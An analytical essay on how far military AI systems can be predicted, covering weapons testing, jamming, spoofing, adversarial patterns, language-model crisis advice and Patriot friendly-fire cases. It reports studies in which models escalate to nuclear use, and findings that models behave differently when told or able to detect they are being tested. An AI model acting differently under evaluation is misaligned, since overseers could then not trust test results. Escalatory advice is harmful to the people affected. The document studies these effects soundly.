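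Some combinations of conditions matter less than others. Snow in July is rare in most places, and engineers can design some differences away, for example by correcting every image for the camera's angle. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes how such constraints reduce the number of distinct conditions, and estimates the risk from conditions with little data using the Good-Turing method. In its basic form, the method estimates the chance that the next case will be a new combination from the share of past cases whose combination occurred exactly once. If 50 of 1,000 recorded flights each met a combination that no other flight met, about 5% of future flights should meet one that nobody has recorded. The estimate assumes that future flights will come from the same mixture of conditions, so a change of season or an enemy offensive makes it out of date.

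### Proving grounds and the front line

Few weapons get close to 300 trials. In fiscal year 2025, the US Navy tested a new radar-hunting missile, the AARGM-ER, three times against simulated air defences in California, and FlightGlobal reports that one test succeeded. With one success in three tests, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 1% to 91%. The missile is not known mainly for machine learning, but an army that tested a machine-learning weapon three times would get a similarly wide interval, and would also have to account for conditions it had not tested.

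The Knifefish is an undersea drone that hunts mines. Its developers trained its classification software on recordings from particular areas. DOT&E's *Knifefish UUV*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office, found that testing took place in similar areas, so the office could not assess how well the system would perform in environments new to it. The test targets were also limited to a few mine types that the developers had already used, so the tests provided no data on other mines.

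Years of service don't necessarily fill such a gap. In a later report, DOT&E said it could not determine the effectiveness of a package of mine-clearing systems for one type of warship. The Navy had put two of the systems into service in fiscal year 2016 without the usual operational tests. The Navy has since supplied data from the fleet's use of them, but DOT&E found the data insufficient.

Ukraine has far more experience with guidance software than any test range could provide. Because jamming often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, many Ukrainian drones now use onboard software to steer the last part of the flight. Trench Art dates the software's large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range ones. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a drone pilot said that a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank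 would have been impossible without the software. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times that interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November.

The published hit rates are difficult to combine. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites a Ukrainian official who said in 2024 that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to between 30% and 50%. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March 2025 that AI-guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit as remotely piloted ones. Three times 30% is 90%, which is possible though remarkable, but four times is 120%, which is impossible. The two estimates must be based on different pilots, places or periods, or on different ways of counting hits. Software may well have improved accuracy a great deal, especially under jamming, but nobody can use these figures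 to forecast the hit rate in a particular place because they are not broken down by weather, terrain or type of target.

Reports from units suggest that such a breakdown would show large differences. A pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the targeting software his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked badly when the target was a vehicle driving over uneven ground. Navigation can depend on the surroundings too. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that find their position by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. Heavy snow or a flood could make the ground look unlike those images, so software that worked perfectly in autumn might fail.

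These hit rates also measure only part of what an autonomous weapon does. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the systems typically don't find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that operators also choose the targets for the Tyuvik, a Russian attack drone. If a person has already chosen the vehicle, a hit shows that the software kept track of it, but not whether the software would have picked that vehicle over a farmer's truck.

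### Operating ranges and warning signals

One remedy is to use a system only where its test results are known to hold. Manufacturers can declare an operating range, and the armed forces can agree to stay inside it. Pilots already do this with aircraft by keeping to simple limits on height, speed and weather. According to the Department of Defense, the method is less dependable for learned systems. An aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly inside its limits, and engineers can use physics to predict where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where such exceptions lie, and unacceptable results can occur at scattered points throughout the range, not only near its edges.

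A crew also has to know whether it is within the approved range of conditions. The viewing angle, which Shaya recommends limiting, is easy to calculate, but the density of fog beside a target 40 kilometres away is hard to determine. Strict ranges also make a system less useful. A munition approved only for clear air would be unavailable for 60% of the foggy mission, and an enemy who knew this could wait for fog before moving.

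Designers can also add software that detects unfamiliar inputs. It compares each new image, or the network's internal response to it, with a record from training, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The munition can then call off its attack or refer the image to an operator. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial images dominated by dust, fog, rain, snow or falling leaves, so that researchers developing such detectors can train a network in one of these conditions and test it in another.

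Suppose a munition encounters 1,000 objects, 100 of them unfamiliar, and its alarm for unfamiliar objects catches 90% of those but also goes off for 5% of the rest. The alarm misses ten unfamiliar objects and rejects 45 that the munition could have classified normally. Making it more sensitive would reduce the misses but increase the false alarms. The 90% figure comes from tests on unfamiliar images the designers thought to collect, so it may not hold for others.

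The alarm would also miss some errors because the image looks normal, as when two Marines are under a cardboard box on a street. A warning about doubtful labels doesn't help when the software produces no label at all, as happened with most of the drones in moderate fog. An alarm that responds to the greyness of the whole picture might still work in fog.

Engineers can train a system on a wider range of conditions. In moderate fog, a detector that Levy Birkental and colleagues trained on both clear and foggy images scored 0.408, while one trained only on clear images scored 0.088. In the thickest fog, the detector trained on both scored only 0.093. These results probably overstate how well it would perform in real fog, which varies in more ways than the ten densities of artificial fog used for both training and testing.

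### Simulated trials and their gap from reality

Testers can use simulation to run trials that they cannot run on physical ranges. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing of all combat scenarios is not feasible, and that simulations can help if testers keep checking them against physical tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has also recommended digital twins, detailed software copies of a system, as part of repeated rather than one-off testing. GAO reports that the Pentagon accepted most of its 13 recommendations at least in part.

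A computer can run 300,000 simulated trials overnight. If none fails, the rule of thumb gives an upper limit of 0.001% on the failure rate, but only for the simulated trucks and roads. The real rate may be much higher if the simulator leaves out something that affects the software. Liu and colleagues note that simulated radar images differ from measured ones in their background clutter, in how targets reflect the signal and in their speckle. A network could depend on these features even though a person might not notice them.

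Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, measured such a gap directly. Working at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, they used AI to turn colour drone photographs into artificial infrared images. Adding these to a vehicle detector's training raised its scores on real infrared images from two collections it had never seen. The score rose from 50.8 to 60.1 out of 100 on a collection similar to the original training images, and from 25.6 to 38.4 on one filmed from much lower down. Detectors trained with real infrared images of the new places still did better.

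The artificial images were clearly useful, particularly where the surroundings differed most. But they were least realistic in the cases an army would rely on most, because a photograph doesn't show whether an engine has been running. The method also needed colour photographs of the new places. Testers eventually need some real trials in a place to find out how wrong a simulation of it is, though perhaps dozens rather than thousands.

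### Software that changes after its tests

Test results apply to a particular version of the software, and an update can change more than its designers intended. If an army installed the model trained on foggy images, described above, as an update, results in fog would improve greatly, but the overall score in clear air would drop from 0.567 to 0.515. A crew used to the old version would have slightly wrong expectations of the system on clear days, and testers who repeated only the fog trials would miss the change.

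How much testing to repeat after an update depends on what changed. When Lenhard and colleagues trained seven network designs on the same images, the scores ranged from 0.648 to 0.759. When they kept one design and changed the training images, the scores ranged from 0.131 to 0.747. Adding new training data may therefore call for more retesting than changing the design, even though it can look like routine maintenance. Repeating 300 trials after every monthly update would take 3,600 trials a year.

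A system that learns during use has no fixed version to test. Designers can avoid this by collecting data in the field but changing the software only in approved updates, though the system will then adapt more slowly to a new enemy tactic. The Department of Defense says that if a system keeps learning in the field, repeated tests must cover the worst case as well as the average. The people who would do this work are already under pressure. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), auditors warned in June that weapons could reach troops faster than the independent test office can examine them.

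Recent general-purpose models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so good test results may be poor evidence of how advisory software built on them will behave in real use.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Armed forces could check how well test results predict a system's behaviour in new conditions by making forecasts before testing there. Testers who had seen only the system's earlier results would forecast its error rate in the new conditions, with a 95% range. A separate team would then run enough trials to measure the rate, against opponents who were free to hide or disguise themselves. If they did this for 40 combinations of place and season, and about 38 of the measured rates fell within the forecast ranges, tests could support forecasts for untested conditions. If only 20 did, commanders would have good reason to trust results only for conditions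 close to those of the tests. The ranges would also have to be narrow enough to affect a decision, since a very wide range would contain almost any measured rate.

The same trials could test the disagreement between Wood and Article 36. Half the forecasters would receive only the test record, and the other half would also learn which features of a scene the software responds to. If the second group forecast results in new places much better, that would be strong evidence that prediction depends on functional understanding. If both groups did equally well, broad testing would look sufficient for systems of that kind.

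Ukraine's armed forces may already have much of the data for a larger study. The study would need a record of every launch, including misses and aborted attacks, with the software version, weather, terrain, type of target and whether a person selected the target. Researchers could fit a model to one season's launches and test how well it forecasts the next season's.

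## How missing, false or reworded information changes behaviour

Software responds only to the data that reach it, so a system's behaviour can change even when the physical scene does not. A system can respond differently to the same aircraft in the same clear sky if a sensor fails or an enemy jams a signal. A language model can give a different answer if a staff officer rewords the question. An operator looking at the scene might notice nothing unusual in any of these cases. Even a log of every launch, with the weather, terrain and type of target, would omit part of what determines the system's behaviour.

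### One aircraft, three answers

Take an air-defence system that decides whether an approaching aircraft is hostile by adding up evidence. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the aircraft is hostile divided by the probability that it is not. Zero means 50%, and each independent piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A total of *L* converts back to a probability as

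probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*))

Most aircraft in the area are harmless, so the system starts at −3, or about 5%. The radar track adds 2 and the infrared image adds 1.5. The system also sends a coded radio query, which the friend-or-foe transponders of friendly aircraft answer automatically. It gets no answer, which adds 1.

−3 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 1.5, or 82%

The system engages anything above 80%, so it will engage this aircraft. If the infrared camera fails, the result depends on how the designers set the software to handle the missing data.

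| What the software does without the camera | Infrared adds | Total | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves infrared out | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Keeps using the last reading | 1.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Treats the blank image as a sign that nothing hot is there | −1.5 | −1.5 | 18% |

If an operator knows that the camera has failed but not which of these rules applies, they can't predict whether the system will fire. Each rule has a use. For example, keeping the last reading makes sense for a second or two, but after a minute the radar may be tracking a different aircraft.

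Jamming the transponder is harder to deal with, because nothing seems to be missing. If an enemy drowns out the query, friendly aircraft are silent too, so silence no longer helps distinguish them from enemy aircraft. The correct total is then 0.5, or 62%. Software that doesn't detect the jamming still reports 82% and engages.

Even a slight suspicion of jamming should change the operator's mind. If hostile aircraft never answer and harmless ones fail to answer 37% of the time, silence adds ln(1/0.37), or about 1, to the log-odds that an aircraft is hostile. If there is a 50% chance of jamming, harmless aircraft will be silent about 68% of the time. Silence then adds only 0.38, and the probability that the aircraft is hostile is 71%. That probability drops below the 80% threshold once the chance of jamming exceeds about 7%.

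The operator has to make two predictions, one about the software and one about the aircraft. Someone who knows the software perfectly can predict that it will report 82% and engage, but must also know about the jamming to realise that the figure is wrong. A display that showed only the final percentage would hide the problem. The operator needs to see which inputs are live, how old they are and how the software handles missing ones.

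### Jammed links, false positions and painted patterns

Jamming is usually detectable, because a receiver can register that it has lost a signal. The operator's prediction then depends on the default response programmed into the system. A loitering munition that loses its link might circle, fly home, destroy itself or continue its attack. If it continues, the operator can no longer abort the attack, because the jamming also blocks the abort command. If it flies home, an enemy who knows this can defeat it with a radio transmitter. An operator who knows the default and expects jamming can easily predict either result.

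Spoofing replaces a real signal with a false one, so the receiver does not detect a loss of signal. Suppose false satellite signals cause a munition to calculate its position as three kilometres west of its true position. It will search an area three kilometres east of the one its crew approved, and its record will show that it stayed inside the boundary. This weakens the case for geographical limits, which otherwise make its behaviour easier to predict. Designers can compare the satellite position with motion sensors or images of the ground. That should catch a sudden jump of three kilometres, but an error that grows by half a metre per second reaches the same size in 100 minutes and is harder to detect.

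Information can also be false without enemy deception. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply office. The embassy had moved a few years earlier, and US officials said their maps and databases did not show its new location. The bombs hit the building the planners had targeted, so knowing more about the weapon would not have helped anyone predict that it would hit an embassy.

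Adversarial patterns are changes to an object's appearance that someone has designed to mislead a classifier. A simplified classifier shows why they can work when ordinary dirt or noise does not. It adds up the brightness of 10,000 pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score:

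10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

In the air-defence example, lowering the score by 2 would turn 82% into 38%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically alter the score by only about 0.02. A tester who added random noise to the images would therefore wrongly conclude that changes this small don't matter.

Real networks are more complicated, and an attacker rarely knows their weights, though a pattern designed against a similar network may still work. A pattern painted on a vehicle also has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, so one that works in a digital image may fail in the field. But an operator who sees odd markings on a vehicle has little basis for predicting whether they will affect the software.

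### Missing reports and false ones

Software that advises commanders faces similar problems, because the written reports it relies on can be incomplete, outdated or planted. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how missing and contradictory information affected nine language models, using 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. In one version they deleted between 20% and 80% of the sentences, and in another they replaced the same shares of the tactical data with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Three AI judges scored each recommendation from 0 to 1, using a checklist that covered the choice of targets and the allocation, timing and protection of forces.

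Claude Opus 4.6, made by the American company Anthropic, had the best scores. It scored 0.84 with full information, 0.82 with 20% missing and 0.74 with 40% missing. A staff that extended this trend in a straight line would have expected about 0.69 with 60% missing, but the score was 0.52. Contradictory data lowered the score more than missing data did, to 0.48 when 40% of the data was contradictory.

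The judges included Claude Opus 4.6 itself, so the exact scores may be somewhat unreliable. How the models failed is more useful for forecasting. When information was missing, they seldom asked for more or became more cautious. They often relied on a simple measure that was still available, such as the number of troops on each side. When reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. An officer can therefore predict that a model probably won't flag a contradiction, even without knowing which report it will follow.

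### The same crisis in different words

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of possible words, each with a probability. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, while at higher settings the same question can produce different answers.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked them to advise the president. The researchers collected answers in sets of 20 and scored how much each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In test texts, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning gave 0.37, so they treated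 0.25 as a sign of a real difference. All five models scored above 0.25 at a temperature of 1.

One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73. The first answer was to withdraw a damaged destroyer and send no more troops for now. The second was to spend $200 million on automated defences for the naval task force and let crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats. Both also included going to the United Nations, and a president could have found either one sensible.

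Setting the temperature to zero turns off chance and makes a model repeatable for one exact text, but two officers will seldom type exactly the same text. Shrivastava and colleagues used this setting and asked the question in 20 equivalent wordings. The answers still differed in meaning, though much less than at a temperature of 1. For most of the models, rewording caused about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2.

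Another early experiment let models act instead of advise. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put eight copies of a model in charge of eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested escalated in some form, often even when the simulation began without a conflict. Sharp rises in escalation were sudden and hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

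These two studies used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, which developers replaced long ago. The studies now matter mainly as the first evidence of a problem that researchers have since measured in newer models on a much larger scale.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and varied which country the model was advising. They gave 9,514 prompts to eight models five times each, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. It chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others on 24% of them.

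Answers can be fairly consistent even if all five match on only 43% of prompts. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it in all five runs only 44% of the time, because 0.85⁵ = 0.44. If every prompt were like that, at least four of the five answers would agree on about 84% of prompts. The actual figure was 67%, so the disagreement must be concentrated in certain prompts. Staff could find out which kinds of question these are before relying on the answers. All five answers matched on 72% of prompts for Google's Gemini, but on only 25% for DeepSeek.

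Some patterns in the results would also help a forecaster. Models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers but threatened it far more often. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may reflect real strategy, since countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek, but lowered it slightly for Meta's Llama.

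Multiple-choice questions are unlike real staff work, and shuffling the options on each run may have added some variation. The study also had no human answers for comparison. Experts' answers might differ from one another as much as each model's own answers vary, though a commander usually knows which expert is speaking.

### Deadlines, languages and a single sentence

Some changes in wording greatly shift a model's typical behaviour, not just how much it varies. An officer who has learned how the model behaves in one setting may therefore predict its behaviour poorly in another.

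In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Payne scored escalation on a scale where full nuclear war is 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 typically peaked at 175 in games without a deadline, above the start of nuclear signalling (125), and at 900 in games with one, above threats of a strategic nuclear attack (850). It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use (450) in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one.

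GPT-5.2's record of restraint misled the other models when they had to forecast its moves. On the final turn of one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which one of the game's random accidents then escalated to full nuclear war. Payne concedes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Claude Sonnet 4 peaked at around 850 with or without a deadline, which made its behaviour easier to forecast but not reassuring.

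The language of a prompt can also change a model's behaviour. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival with nuclear weapons. In a scenario where the country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs when the prompt was in English and in none of 30 when it was in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English raised the launch rate to 93%. When the instruction named Japanese instead and the prompt stayed in English, the rate was 37%.

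Telling a model to reason in the language of the question could more than double its launch rate, which few people would guess. The setting was artificial, because Touchent presented it as a game, told the models to win and made launching a risk-free way to win. Five of the nine models showed no language effect and launched in most runs in every language, so a forecast of "launch" would usually have been right for them. But two allied staffs that asked Claude the same question in their own languages could have received opposite advice.

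The most recent of these experiments tested the effect of opening a prompt with "You are tested for alignment with human values", a sentence that might appear in any safety evaluation. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, from 0 to 100. The prompt described the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost each as either low or high. Chupilkin tried all 32 combinations ten times on each model, with and without the opening sentence.

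That sentence lowered the average answer from 20.7 to 7.3. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence on the answers in 17 of the 20 models, but when it was included, civilian deaths had the largest influence in 12, mainly because the chance of success mattered less. A tester who announced the purpose of the test would therefore misjudge how willing the models are and, for many models, what their willingness depends on.

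All 20 models showed a drop, but it ranged from 5 points to 27, so a forecaster could predict its direction better than its size. Researchers know much more than they did in 2024 about which changes affect which models, and some of the effects are consistent enough to plan for. But they found each effect by testing for it, and nobody has a theory that predicts the effects in advance.

### What armed forces are known to be using

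Armed forces already use these models, but little is publicly known about how. Euronews' *Inside the US's AI plans for defence and future warfare* (2026) cites American media reports that Claude helped with the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and with preparations for an operation against Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that AI programs including Claude were probably part of the US campaign against Iran. The Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using them.

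CBS News reported that Claude was the only large language model running on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari*, which cites MIT Technology Review, says this version was derived from the public one and built into Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and analysis software. It also reports a plan to train other companies' models on classified data. Experiments on public models are therefore relevant to the military versions, but special instructions, documents and training could change the results in either direction.

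Anthropic then fell out with the Pentagon because the company refused to drop limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March, the Pentagon called for Anthropic's technology to be removed from military operations within six months. On 31 August, defence officials announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Gemini on the department's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By 11 September, the department was on course to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

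A change of supplier, like a software update, can make officers' knowledge of a system out of date. Jensen and colleagues compared their eight models in pairs on the escalation scenarios, and the answers differed significantly in 27 of the 28 pairs. The two models that were most alike on escalation were among the least alike on arms control, so experience with a new model on one subject may be a poor guide to how it will behave on another.

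Public evidence shows that the US military has access to several language models and has probably used at least one in planning real operations, but it doesn't show what anyone asked the model, what the model output, or whether that output changed a decision.

### Whether a human check makes this harmless

Defenders of such systems can reply that this unpredictability doesn't matter as long as a person makes the decision. Commanders have always received conflicting advice, and they can reject advice without having predicted it. This is largely right for a single proposal to use nuclear weapons, put to a leader who has other advisers and time to think, because a wild recommendation would stand out.

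However, most unpredictable advice seems reasonable. GPT-4's two answers about the damaged destroyer would have led the navy to act differently, but each looked plausible on its own. An officer who received only one would have had no reason to suspect that the other was nearly as likely. Both answers would have passed a check on whether the advice was acceptable, and chance would have determined which policy the president considered.

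A human check also fails when the person and the software depend on the same false data. In the air-defence example, an officer sees the reported 82% and the silent transponder. If the officer takes the silence as confirmation, forgetting that the software has already counted it, the total rises from 1.5 to 2.5 and the probability from 82% to 92%, so the check makes the error worse. It would have helped only if the officer had a separate source of information, such as a warning that the enemy was jamming.

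The number of targets makes review harder. Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day in the Iran campaign and striking most of them, with a human still in the loop. At that rate, a single team working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each target, and ten teams would have about 14 minutes. If 6% of the proposed targets were wrong and reviewers caught 90% of the mistakes, 6 of the 60 mistakes would get through each day. If half of the mistakes came from false data that the reviewers also saw, and they caught only 20% of those and still 90% of the rest, 27 would get through.

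These rates are invented, and real reviewers may do better. How far people defer to machines is a separate question, which researchers have only begun to test on soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) does so by comparing future US officers with members of the public. But even a reviewer who never deferred to a machine would miss mistakes that nothing in front of them revealed. And if a model leaves a report of refugees out of its summary, the omission does not appear as a recommendation that the reviewer could reject.

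Staffs can check a model's advice better by asking the same question more than once. If a model recommends a blockade in 30% of runs, an officer who asks once has a 70% chance of not seeing that recommendation. The chance falls to 17% after five runs and below 0.1% after 20. Asking in several wordings and languages would also show how much the advice depends on them. Repeated runs show the officer the range of likely answers, though not which one the model will give next, and the officer can treat divided answers as a warning.

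Agreement between runs does not show that a model's advice is good. In the escalation scenarios, Gemini was both the most consistent model and the one that most often chose to use nuclear weapons.

### Changing the data and keeping the scene

Researchers could test how well operators predict a system's behaviour by keeping a scene fixed and changing only the information the system receives. For an air-defence system, they would replay the same flights with a failed camera, a jammed transponder, a false position or an old map. Before each replay, operators would estimate the probability that the system will engage. Half of them would know which inputs were live and how the software handles missing data, while the others would know only that conditions were difficult. If the first group had much better Brier scores, armed forces would have good reason to include that information in training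 and on the display. If neither group did better than giving the same probability every time, the operators could not predict the system's behaviour under these conditions.

For an advisory model, the test should use the same system that a headquarters uses, with the same instructions and documents. Twenty officers would read the same intelligence file and each write a question in their own words. Colleagues who know the system would forecast its recommendations, and the researchers would score the forecasts in the same way.

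A further trial could settle the objection about human checks by testing whether they keep the model's unpredictability from affecting decisions. Several hundred officers would face the same crisis. Some would get no advice, and the rest would each get one recommendation drawn at random from the model's answers to the 20 questions. If the advised officers' decisions had little to do with which recommendation they received, the human check would be working. If officers advised to blockade mostly ordered a blockade, and those advised to negotiate mostly negotiated, the model's unpredictability would be carrying over into their decisions.

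## How well people forecast what AI systems will do

Officers who read a model's advice and crews who operate a weapon already have expectations about how the system will behave. They may have watched it succeed a few times, or assume that tasks hard for people are also hard for the system. Often they rely mainly on what their instructors told them. Any of these can mislead them, even about a system that behaves consistently. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, misplaced expectations contributed to the deaths of three airmen shot down by their own side.

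### A Tornado on its way home

Just before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot air-defence battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to a summary of the official British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the battery crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

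The software had compared the aircraft's flight path with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Those criteria covered the many types available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado did not reply because of a separate fault in its transponder, most likely caused by a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the airmen did not know that it was not replying. The battery could send the encrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the wider picture of the airspace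 that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had focused on generic threats, not on the threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they didn't know that, and waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had been a missile.

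The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the crew's training and the rules of engagement. US Central Command also investigated and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The two findings are compatible because the board counted some of those procedures and rules among the contributory factors.

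A crew can trust a system too much even if the system is very accurate. In a hypothetical campaign, 10,000 tracks cross a battery's display, of which ten are anti-radiation missiles and the rest are friendly aircraft. The software recognises all ten missiles but also mislabels 0.5% of the aircraft, about 50, as missiles. It is right about 99.5% of the tracks, yet only 10 of its 60 warnings, or 17%, are genuine. A crew that knows only the 99.5% figure will expect nearly every warning to be real. Crews therefore need to practise with false alarms, not just hear that the system is accurate.

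### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) that batteries kept the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. In automatic mode the software fires unless an operator stops it, but with the launchers on standby, no missile could launch.

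In early April, the Patriot system falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready would fire. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White, and mentions a third incident in which a US jet fired on a Patriot radar.

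The rule that caused the launch was simple, but the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Commanders had introduced standby as a safeguard, but because of it, a routine order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. An Army board found that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight, and says the crews in both cases did what the Army had trained them to do.

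By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 missile engagements in that war were against friendly aircraft. He blames the Army for trusting the system naively and for failing to prepare crews to supervise it, which he regards as a different job from operating a weapon by hand. Success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had made the Army complacent, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

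Hawley had warned of such problems in a 1992 working paper, and a specialist on the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He therefore has some stake in this account, though the British inquiry independently criticised the crew's training. He says his field can predict very well which kinds of error people will make with automation, but only very poorly when or how often they will make them. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot losses as one of four cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software also cause accidents. The overly broad criteria fit that argument, because the crew could not have changed them by being more vigilant.

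Distrusting a system's correct output can be just as deadly. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. More recently, in December 2024, a US Navy ship mistook a friendly fighter for a Houthi missile and shot it down, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both aviators ejected safely.

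### Guessing from a few answers

People who use a general-purpose language model can't try it on every task, so they extrapolate from the tasks they have tried. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such extrapolation from online participants, using questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate.

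For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's view of how it would do on the other. They saw no reason why a correct answer about a television comedy should affect their view of the model's arithmetic. People were more likely to revise their view after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%), according to a statistical model fitted to their answers.

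The researchers then used this statistical model to estimate how well people's expectations would match the real performance of eight language models. They varied how confident a user had to be before relying on an answer. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user who needed to be only 50% sure, scoring 0.569 out of 1. It came last, with 0.379, for a user who needed to be 99% sure, so that a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best score at that level, 0.392.

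A model that is at least as good as another on every question can still give its users more wrong answers if its failures are harder to predict. Suppose one model correctly answers all 100 of a staff's questions about travel times but fails all 100 about fuel. The staff soon notice and use it only for travel times, so every answer they rely on is right. A second model gets all the travel times right and half of the fuel questions. The staff see some impressive answers about fuel, rely on the model for everything, and get 50 wrong answers out of 200.

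The actual differences between models at the 99% level were small, and Vafa and colleagues estimated people's beliefs instead of asking about each model directly. Participants saw only one answer before revising their estimates, whereas a staff officer might see hundreds. The finding is best read as a reason to check whether a more capable model is also easier to forecast, instead of assuming it is.

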